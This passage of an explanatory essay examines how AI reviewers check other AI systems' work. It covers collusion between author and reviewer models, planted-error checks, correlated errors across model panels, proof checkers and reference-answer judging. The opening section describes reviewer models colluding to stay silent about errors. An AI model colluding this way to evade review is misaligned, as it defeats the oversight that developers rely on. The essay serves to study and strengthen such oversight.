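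Collusion works only if every party whose report could expose the error stays quiet, so adding parties can make collusion harder without anyone having to trust the individual systems. If each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of reporting an error that the author wants to pass, and they decide independently, the chance that all five stay quiet is about 33%. With ten reviewers, it falls to 11%. If the reviewers are copies that always make the same decision, the chance that they all stay quiet is 80%, however many there are.

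Independence is therefore a weak point, and so is the number of parties. A coding agent and one reviewer have no third party that might expose collusion unless somebody adds one. Drexler's conclusion also concerns systems that answer questions and don't act on their own, whereas a coding agent edits files and runs commands. His conclusion is best read as a claim that people can design arrangements in which collusion fails. It gives no assurance about two models that somebody has connected without such a design.

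The measures from Gujarat also help prevent collusion. Random assignment makes it harder for an author and a reviewer to rely on each other, and separate rewards leave them less to share. Rewarding reviewers for reporting errors gives each of them a reason to break an agreement, but the reward must depend on the error being real, or reviewers would gain from false alarms.

A developer can also plant known errors in the work that reviewers receive. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which a supervisor randomly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports the change. Duflo and colleagues considered backchecks a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution already varies at random. With code, planting an error is often easier than rechecking a whole review. A reviewer that lets through 30% of such errors would catch all ten of ten planted errors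 less than 3% of the time.

Missing a planted error doesn't prove collusion, because the reviewer may not have recognized it. The most informative errors are ones the reviewer reliably catches in an unfamiliar author's work. If it passes similar errors from one particular author, the developer has reason to look more closely at that reviewer and author. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or a good score on them will be weak evidence about the rest of the reviewer's work.

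### Honest reviewers who don't know

None of these measures gives a reviewer new information about the work. If the agent in the customer-list story wrongly believes that the library call sorts its rows, it will sincerely report that the function meets every requirement, even if a grader rewards it only for honesty. OpenAI found the same limit in its tests, where nearly all the failures to confess came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes that the model hadn't noticed.

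Stronger penalties make a reviewer object more readily, but they don't help it tell faulty functions from sound ones. A reviewer that can't tell them apart might put the probability of an error at 5% for every function. With a 20% recheck rate, the reviewer does better to approve unless the penalty exceeds 100 times the gain from approval. Above that, it does better to object to every function, including the 95% that are sound.

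The auditors in Gujarat had the training and equipment to measure chimney emissions, and the reform gave them the money and a reason to do it. But an agent with a false belief about a library call may not think to check it, however strong its reason to be accurate, because it doesn't know the belief is in doubt.

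## Using different reviewers

Another model might have learned that the library call in the customer-list story returns its rows in no particular order. It could then catch a mistake that the author would approve even in an honest review. Using a different reviewer also avoids any leniency the author might show toward its own work. But if the second model learned the same false belief about the call, it will approve the function too, and the bug will remain despite two approvals. The value of a second reviewer therefore depends on error correlation, the degree to which two reviewers are wrong on the same items.

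### How often two models accept the same error

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term "false agreement" for cases where two models both accept a false claim. Suppose one model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the other a share p₂. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Then

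**false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of correlation.

Suppose the author accepts 20% of false claims, and a developer can choose among four reviewers:

| Reviewer | False claims it accepts | Error correlation with the author | False agreement | Author's errors it catches |
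|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| Less similar, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| Similar, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% | 68% |
| Less similar, less accurate | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% | 46% |

Halving the reviewer's error rate helps more here than lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The less similar but less accurate reviewer is worse than the similar one. Greater accuracy also guarantees a limit on false agreement, which diversity doesn't, because the rate of false agreement can't exceed the lower of the two error rates. If the author accepts 20% of false claims and the reviewer accepts 10%, the reviewer must catch at least half of the author's errors, however correlated the two are. Neither the formula nor the catch rate includes false alarms, so a developer has to count those separately.

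### Pairing models from different families

The correlations in the table come from an experiment by Gorbett and colleagues in which 15 open models from five families, such as Llama and Qwen, judged ready-made claims from five datasets. To compare families, the researchers used two kinds of probes instead of the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a verdict from a model's internal activity.

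With one kind, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. False agreement was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With the other kind, the correlation was also lower for different families (0.35 compared with 0.42), but false agreement was higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

Correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement, so a drop of this size lowered false agreement by about one percentage point. Rates of false agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Two families had only one model each in the study, and both models were less accurate than average, which made the cross-family pairs look worse. Without those two models, false agreement under the second kind of probe was 8.4% both within and across families. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only models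 of similar size, even the drop in correlation was no longer statistically clear, but only 72 comparisons remained.

They found the same pattern when they compared probes with written answers. When both were set to accept the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for written answers and 9.1% for the first kind of probe. Almost all the improvement came from greater accuracy, which lowered the chance term p₁p₂ from 9.3% to 5.4%. The correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

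These models were judging claims that neither had written. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may correlate more when one model checks another's output. Even so, the range from 0.5% to 29% is a good reason to measure a particular pair of models instead of assuming that different brands will make different mistakes.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of it without knowing this. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is false. The share of pairs in which this happens, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor, is a lower bound on false agreement.

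Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the floor is 6%. The floor excludes the other four pairs because at least one model rejected the true claim. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their verdicts are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth.

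A shared knowledge gap will often take that form. Two models that believe the library call sorts its rows will accept "the call sorts its rows" and reject "the call does not sort its rows." The floor is better at exposing models that accept whatever they are given, as Phi-4 did when it accepted both "yes" and "no" as answers to the same medical question.

For written answers, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the floor was only 2% to 11%. Gorbett and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the same verdicts can raise the floor without an assumption about which claims are true. A high floor is therefore a reliable warning, provided the paired claims are opposites, but a floor of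 zero is weak evidence that two reviewers are independent.

### Nine judges, about two votes

A developer who doubts one reviewer might take a majority vote from a panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct.

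To express the overlap between the judges' errors, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ between pairs, then

**effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)**

With φ = 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and with φ = 1 they are worth one. Kohli measured φ = 0.391, which gives

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel also did little or no better than its best member:

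| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Prediction if the judges voted independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge is harsh, because a developer can identify that judge only by scoring all of them against known answers. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged about 67.5% accuracy, so the panel was still a better choice than a judge picked at random.

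Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct label than it seems. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and about 29 of those labels were wrong. If the judges had made their errors independently, they would almost never have all agreed on a wrong label.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. Using judges from different families didn't solve the problem either. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and a panel of the best judge from each family was worth 1.93 votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the full panel's worth to 1.94 votes.

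Human annotators did better, with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Kohli calculated this by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, so the estimate can't reflect one person's habitual mistakes. The human majority also defined the correct answer, so a misconception that most people shared would count as correct. Both features favor the humans, so the real difference may be smaller.

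### A correlated panel that beat every member

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, got a better result from a panel with nearly the same amount of overlap. Its 21 judges, made from seven models with three different prompts each, decided whether a product's description supported a stated detail, contradicted it, or left it open. For example, "Silver Finish" in a title supports the color silver, contradicts black, and leaves the weight open. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was still right about 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for its best member.

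Part of that lead may come from how the researchers set the correct answers. Each item came with a label from the software that generated it. If the panel's majority matched that label, as it did for 88.9% of items, the researchers accepted the label without human review, and the panel automatically scored a point. An expert decided only the rest. An expert later audited 400 of the accepted labels and found 12 wrong. After weighting, that implies the panel got credit for a wrong answer on about 2.1% of all items.

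This probably isn't enough to reverse the result. The lead would disappear only if the best judge had been right in roughly three-quarters of the cases where the panel and the generated label were both wrong. Whether a panel will beat its best member therefore depends on how much the members' errors overlap, how far the best member is ahead of the others, and whether the others outvote its mistakes more often than its correct answers.

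The experiment also compared changing the model with changing the prompt. The error correlation was 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. Three different models with one prompt each averaged 91.8% accuracy, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%. A developer with a budget for three reviews would have done better here using three models.

Unanimous verdicts were more trustworthy than in Kohli's test, and the audit found no errors in the 100 it included. Reviewers are less likely to share a misreading when judging whether a title mentions a color than when judging what a sentence implies.

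In both experiments, the judges voted separately. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu tested what happens when models see one another's answers. Models abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when a panel unanimously gave a wrong answer as when the panel was divided. On one set of questions, groups of different models were 60% to 66% accurate after seeing one another's answers and revising their own, while their best members were 71% to 77% accurate alone. These were small open models answering multiple-choice questions, so the effect may be a different size in code review. Still, collecting each reviewer's verdict before showing it the others takes no extra work.

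### Stronger models and similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with about 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

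In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for how often two models would agree by chance, given their accuracy. One likely reason is that a strong model's remaining errors fall on hard questions with a tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share errors, because they would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

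The trend doesn't mean that pairs of stronger models let more errors through. When author and reviewer have the same error rate p, the false-agreement formula implies that the reviewer catches this share of the author's errors:

**(1 − p)(1 − ρ)**

With p = 20% and ρ = 0.36, the pair jointly accepts 9.8% of false claims, and the reviewer catches 51% of the author's errors. If a later generation had p = 5% and ρ = 0.6, which are invented numbers, the pair would jointly accept 3.1% of false claims, but the reviewer would catch 38% of the author's errors. A second reviewer can therefore become less useful while the whole arrangement becomes safer.

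Correlated errors also distort scores. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

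Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but it needn't involve leniency, since a judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a setup that rules out leniency. They used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, so the judging model never assessed the other models' answers. This still inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because shared wrong answers counted as right. A developer who replaces self-review with review by a closely related model may therefore remove the distortion but leave most of the knowledge gap.

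### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's output. The system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Without discussing the work with each other, the students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

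Six of the 27 programs never failed in a million tests, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, two or more programs failed, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

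Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it never works. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same task to coding agents. They used five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The main shared mistake, made by many programs, was to draw the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which isn't always the same one.

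Changing the tool or the language did not remove the overlap in failures. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same tests. Among pairs from different tools, 87 of 158 did.

Voting still helped. A single program failed an average of 387 times, compared with 131 for a group of three using a majority vote. The single-program average exaggerates the benefit, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the total. Without it, the average is about 173. The share with no failures rose more modestly, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. Voting removed mistakes that only one of the three programs had made, but when two of them used the wrong circle, they outvoted the third.

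### Changing the method instead of the model

The same model can also approach a problem differently. A false belief about sorted rows matters when writing the customer-list function, but not when only stating what the merged list must contain. A reviewer that works from such a statement might therefore avoid the author's mistake even if it knows no more than the author.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, tested a version of this idea on specifications, which state in formal logic what a program's output must be. Their method has four steps:

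1. The model writes ten draft specifications of a task.
2. Software cuts the drafts into reusable pieces in two different ways, and so creates two small languages for that task. A specification has a different structure in each, so the model can't carry it from one to the other by swapping words.
3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. A logic solver looks for a specification in one language that is equivalent to one in the other, and the method accepts only those that match.

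On the easier of two sets of programming tasks, about 60% of the accepted specifications passed every correctness test, compared with 52% when the researchers accepted the most common meaning among 30 ordinary samples. On the harder set, the figures were 57% and 43%. These are averages over three model settings.

The method was also much more selective. It accepted a specification for 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, while voting accepted one for 73% and 49%. Some of the gain in correctness may therefore come from accepting no specification on difficult tasks. The rate at which two wrong specifications had the same meaning is a more direct measure of shared errors. It fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on the easier set and from 10.1% to 5.7% on the harder one, so changing the language reduced shared errors, but only by a few percentage points.

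Using two languages was not enough by itself. When Dai and colleagues built each language from a different random half of the drafts and dropped the requirement that the structures differ, the share of correct specifications fell by a relative 15%. Kohli's reworded prompts had a similar weakness because the judges received new instructions but could still approach the task in the same way.

Most of the wrong specifications that the method accepted came from tasks where none of the model's drafts was correct. If a model misunderstands a task, it can express the same misunderstanding in two languages, and the solver will confirm that the two versions match.

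## Checking against tools, experts and known answers

Tool grounding means basing the verdict on something outside the model's own opinion, such as a test run, a proof checker or a retrieved document. For example, the customer-list function will fail when run on rows in random order, whatever any model believes about the library call.

A check improves a review only if its result can contradict the reviewer and then decides the verdict. Having the evidence in view isn't enough. In one experiment, *Verification Mirage*, the audit of medical image questions, replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset and had the models check the same answers again. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. Some of the replacements may have shown the same condition, but the nearly equal figures suggest that their verdicts rarely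 depended on the detail that separated right answers from wrong ones.

Another experiment tested the effect of basing the verdict on new evidence. The models answered each question again without seeing the first answer. Counting the new answer as a vote left accuracy at 63.0%. When the models instead used a new observation of the image to choose between the two answers, accuracy rose to 64.3%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 63.2% to 48.3%.

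### What each kind of check can certify

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test run | The program gave the expected output on these inputs | Other inputs, and whether the expected output is right |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement and assumptions say what people meant |
| Retrieved document | A source agrees with the claim | Whether the source is correct, current and about the same thing |
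| Expert judgment | Someone with relevant knowledge approves the work | Errors the expert missed, and questions on which experts disagree |
| Reference answer | The answer matches one that somebody has accepted as correct | Whether the reference is right, and whether other answers are too |

A tool can also miss a mistake when the author sets up the check using the same false belief that caused it. Programmers often test a function by replacing a library call with a stand-in that returns prepared rows. An agent that believes the real call sorts its rows will probably prepare sorted rows, and the customer-list function will pass. A test that makes the real call would expose the bug. Having someone other than the author choose the test inputs, or generating them at random, also helps.

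### Asking the same model a narrower question

*Verification Mirage* also introduces MirageCheck, which tries to get a more informative check out of the same model, with no tools or outside critic. It re-examines only the answers that the model has already accepted. The model first answers the question again in a fresh context, which provides a rival answer. Three steps follow:

1. **Contrast.** The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question about the visible detail that would decide between them.
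2. **Measure.** In a fresh context, the model sees the image and that question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. **Bind.** The model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which was the original, and picks the one that the observation supports. The original answer stays accepted only if the model picks it.

Suppose the original answer places a rib fracture on the left and the rival answer places it on the right. Contrast might produce the question of which side of the image shows a broken rib. Measure provides an observation that answers it, and Bind matches that observation to one of the two answers. The rival answer determines what to look for but doesn't count as evidence.

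MirageCheck's main result is a 14.6-point reduction in false acceptance compared with the best alternative in the study, in which the model describes the image before it sees the proposed answer. The published averages don't quite agree, however. Averaged by model, false acceptance fell from 59.4% to 44.8%, the reported 14.6 points. Averaged by dataset, it fell from 58.9% to 39.5%, or 19.4 points, although both sets of averages should cover the same 30 combinations of model and dataset. Ordinary self-review accepted about 71% of wrong answers, so even the higher MirageCheck average of 44.8% is about 26 points lower.

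Part of that improvement comes from rejecting more answers, both right and wrong. Judging from the averages by model, the share of right answers rejected rose from about 19% under ordinary self-review to 36%. But MirageCheck was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On one dataset, it raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 64.2%, whereas rejecting the same number of accepted answers at random lowered it to 55.3%.

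### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

MirageCheck gave the models no new training or facts, so it raised the detection rate d by drawing on knowledge and perceptual ability that they already had but weren't using in ordinary review. This closes part of a knowledge gap only if the gap is defined broadly enough to include knowledge that a reviewer has but fails to use, no matter whose work it is reviewing.

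The results on the hardest questions support this reading. On a dataset of expert-level medical questions, MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 76.1% to 42.2%, but it accepted only about 46% of the right answers. Its balanced accuracy was 51.8%, close to guessing and slightly below the 52.0% of ordinary self-review. The models had become stricter without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They may have lacked the medical knowledge, although it's also possible that these questions depended on more than one visible detail.

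MirageCheck didn't help the models find many right answers either. In the five-round correction experiment, ordinary self-review lowered accuracy, while with MirageCheck accuracy ended almost exactly where it started, at 41.3%.

Less distorted judgment probably explains little of the improvement. On a subset of one dataset, leaving out the Contrast step raised false acceptance from 53.0% to 72.4%. Telling the model which answer was the original during the Bind step raised it by only 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. Asking a sharper question therefore seems to have mattered more than hiding which answer was the original in the Bind step, although the Measure step was still blind when the Bind step was not.

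MirageCheck also requires many model calls, averaging 9.2 per answer on the two datasets where the researchers recorded every call. It also depends on the rival answer differing in a useful way. If the model repeats its mistake when it answers again, as these models usually did, comparing the two answers can't expose the mistake.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts

A proof checker can reject an argument even when every model marks it correct. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, all produced by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

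OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows that none of the three had Lean code. OpenAI had warned in its notes to the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

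A proof checker reliably catches mistakes like a sign error, because the next step no longer follows. That is a better reason to trust the checked proofs than the withdrawals, which alone are weak evidence that the manuscripts with Lean code are more reliable. All three withdrawals came from one error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error placed at random would more likely than not have landed in one of those.

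Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes including repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer hypotheses. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expects people to find more errors.

### What the proof checker has proved

Lean checks that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. It can't check whether the statement expresses what the mathematician meant, or whether it matches the theorem announced in the accompanying paper. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a count from the Xena post that, of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

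One of these papers announces a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is an impressive achievement but not the headline result, according to the post. OpenAI never said the code covered the headline result, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

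A mistaken assumption can be harder to notice. Suppose the agent in the customer-list story proves that if the library call returns its rows in alphabetical order, the merged list contains every customer. The statement is true, and a proof checker will rightly accept the proof. But the function still loses customers, because the call doesn't return its rows in that order. The agent's false belief is now one of the theorem's assumptions.

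The risk is greater when one model writes both the proof and the formal statement. In an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also wrote a Lean certificate for each. Lean would catch a faulty step in a certificate, but the model could carry a misunderstanding of the problem from its argument into the formal statement.

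Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with the original problem, and check that the code contains no placeholder or extra assumption in place of a proof. This usually takes much less work than checking the whole argument, but it requires someone who understands the problem. Four days after the October release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, a Xena post said that the tests needed for AI-written Lean code had still not been done systematically for this release. The post also mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept an invalid proof. A badly chosen formal statement can mislead people even when the checker has no such fault.

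### When the answer key contradicts the judge

A language model reviewing an answer may give its own belief more weight than the answer key. Supplying a reference answer may therefore not make up for the model's missing knowledge, even though the model only has to compare the two answers.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this with 13 judge models and four sets of factual questions. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and asked each judge to grade two answers, one that matched the new reference and one that matched the old. The task was only to decide whether an answer agreed with the reference provided. With random replacements from the same category, such as one person's name for another's, several judges did very badly on science questions:

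| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Always answering "incorrect" would have scored 50%. The judges' most common failure was rejecting an answer that clearly matched the replaced reference. More plausible replacements lowered accuracy less, with GPT-4o's falling only to 77.1%. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step prompting didn't solve the problem.

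Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't reliably better at following the reference. But GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset, and the Qwen model did much better with reasoning than without. The problem may therefore be much smaller for current models, most of which reason before they answer.

The replaced references were also false, so a judge that overrules one breaks its instructions but has a correct factual belief. With a knowledge gap, the reference is true and the judge's belief is false. Lee and colleagues have some evidence on this case too, from questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly. Judges graded these questions with nearly the same accuracy whether the reference was true or matched their own wrong answer. Perhaps judges hold the beliefs behind their wrong answers less firmly than they hold well-known scientific facts.

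For answers with a fixed form, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, a developer can have ordinary software compare them with the reference answer, so that a model's disagreement with it can't affect the verdict.

### Correct answers missing from the key

Software that compares text exactly has the opposite weakness of rejecting correct answers that nobody thought to list. In a pilot test in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), exact matching accepted none of 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of 115 correct ones.

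A language model can recognize a paraphrase of a reference answer, but it can't tell from the reference answers alone that they are incomplete or out of date. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that a dataset's labels marked as incorrect but human annotators found factually correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, these answers received average scores of about 0.3 from model judges given only the reference answers, and 0.65 to 0.78 from judges also given retrieved facts.

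Feng and colleagues built a grader around this difference. The grader normally accepts an answer that matches a reference. Otherwise, it uses a short note based on retrieved Wikipedia passages. The search uses only the question, so the proposed answer can't affect which evidence it finds. MirageCheck hides both answers during its Measure step for a similar reason.

On new questions, this grader scored correct answers an average of 0.082 below full marks, compared with 0.198 for the best judge that used references alone. But it gave wrong answers an average score of 0.073, compared with 0.027 for that judge. Retrieved facts thus prevented many false rejections but led to somewhat more credit for wrong answers. A developer who mainly worries about accepting wrong answers might prefer the stricter judge.

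Gaps in the references also distort measurements of the reviewer. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in the dataset were factually correct, whereas only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. A perfect reviewer would therefore accept about 30 of every 100 answers marked incorrect, and each would count as a false acceptance under the dataset's labels. A match with the references is thus much better evidence that an answer is right than a mismatch is that it is wrong. A researcher should have someone check a sample of a reviewer's supposed errors before concluding that the reviewer is lenient or ignorant.

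### Work without a clear answer

No test run or reference answer can settle whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. The usual standard is expert judgment, and models may not be able to reproduce it. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

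With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. A score somewhat below 50% may also be due to chance. The results therefore give no sign that newer models are better at judging research, but they don't establish that newer models are worse.

If people match the labels only 77% of the time, the labels are judgments on which informed people often disagree, unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem. A model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with one label, but if it disagrees with about half of them, it is still a poor substitute for the experts, and asking it for a second review would be unlikely to help.

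Experts may know things the model doesn't, but a developer can afford only a little of their time. One option is to have experts label a small sample and let a model judge the rest.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often a model's answers are correct. A judge model can grade thousands of them cheaply, but its grades may be too generous or too harsh. The developer has experts label a random sample, measures how the judge's grades differ from the experts' labels, and uses the difference to correct the estimate. The better the judge's grades track the true ones, the fewer expert labels the developer needs.

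Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

The reason lies in the correlation ρ between the judge's grades and the true ones. With an unlimited supply of judge grades, the standard correction gives

**labels needed with the judge ÷ labels needed without it = 1 − ρ²**

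Suppose the model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and 90 of the judge's 100 grades are correct. The judge helps most if it flags all ten wrong answers and also ten right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and the developer needs 560 expert labels instead of 1,000. If the judge instead flags five right answers and misses five wrong ones, ρ² is 0.20, and the developer needs about 800 labels. As both accuracies rise together toward 100%, the best-case ρ² approaches 0.5.

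A judge's 90% accuracy doesn't show that it is useful here, because a judge that marked every answer as correct would be right just as often. That judge would save no expert labels, since its grades contain no information about which answers are wrong. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, real judges saved even fewer labels than the theoretical limit allows.

The limit is especially relevant to self-review, where a model judges its own answers. A model can escape it only if it checks answers more accurately than it produces them. That may be possible when the model can run a test, or when checking is easier than solving, as with substituting a solution into an equation. The limit applies to estimates of average accuracy, not to finding individual errors, so a judge that saves few expert labels may still find bugs worth fixing, as long as somebody can confirm they are real.

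## Whether to diagnose first, and how to choose

A team whose coding agent keeps approving its own bugs can buy expert time, add a second model, write more tests, or simply move the review to a fresh context. The argument for finding the cause before choosing has four premises:

1. Every error that a self-reviewing model misses comes from either distorted judgment or a shared knowledge gap.
2. Each remedy acts mainly on one of the two.
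3. A developer can measure beforehand which one lets more errors through.
4. Acting on that measurement catches more errors, for the same money, than spreading the effort over both.

### Two causes and their remedies

The first premise is true by definition, because a reviewer either would or wouldn't have missed the same error in a stranger's work. But each cause can cover several problems. Tsui measured how the activity inside two small models changed when an error moved from the user's turn to the model's own. Reversing that change made the models correct more of the errors in their own turn. Adding the word "Wait" had a similar benefit but hardly affected that part of the activity, so it seems to work in another way. A reviewer with a low r may therefore need a fresh context, a prompt to look again, or both.

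A low d is just as ambiguous. A reviewer may be unable to tell faulty work from sound work, or it may see the difference but object only when it is very sure. In signal detection theory, which describes how an observer decides whether a signal is present, the first is a problem of sensitivity and the second a problem of criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from models deciding whether to use a tool. Two models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool and the other used it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have. More knowledge might help both, but the first also needed to use the tool more often and the second less often. A reviewer's false alarms help to separate the two problems. If it misses many errors and almost never objects to sound work, its criterion may be too high. If it misses many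 errors and also objects to a lot of sound work, it probably can't tell the two kinds of work apart.

The second premise has direct support, though from agents doing tasks rather than from reviewers. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran about 720,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks. They varied the model, its written instructions, the amount of computing it could use, and the harness, which is the software that runs the model's tools and returns error messages. They labeled the causes of failures before looking at which change would fix them. For failures from missing knowledge or weak reasoning, a stronger model gained 64.5 percentage points more than the other changes did on average. For failures in execution, a richer harness gained 9.6 points more. For failures to follow a procedure, added instructions had no clear advantage.

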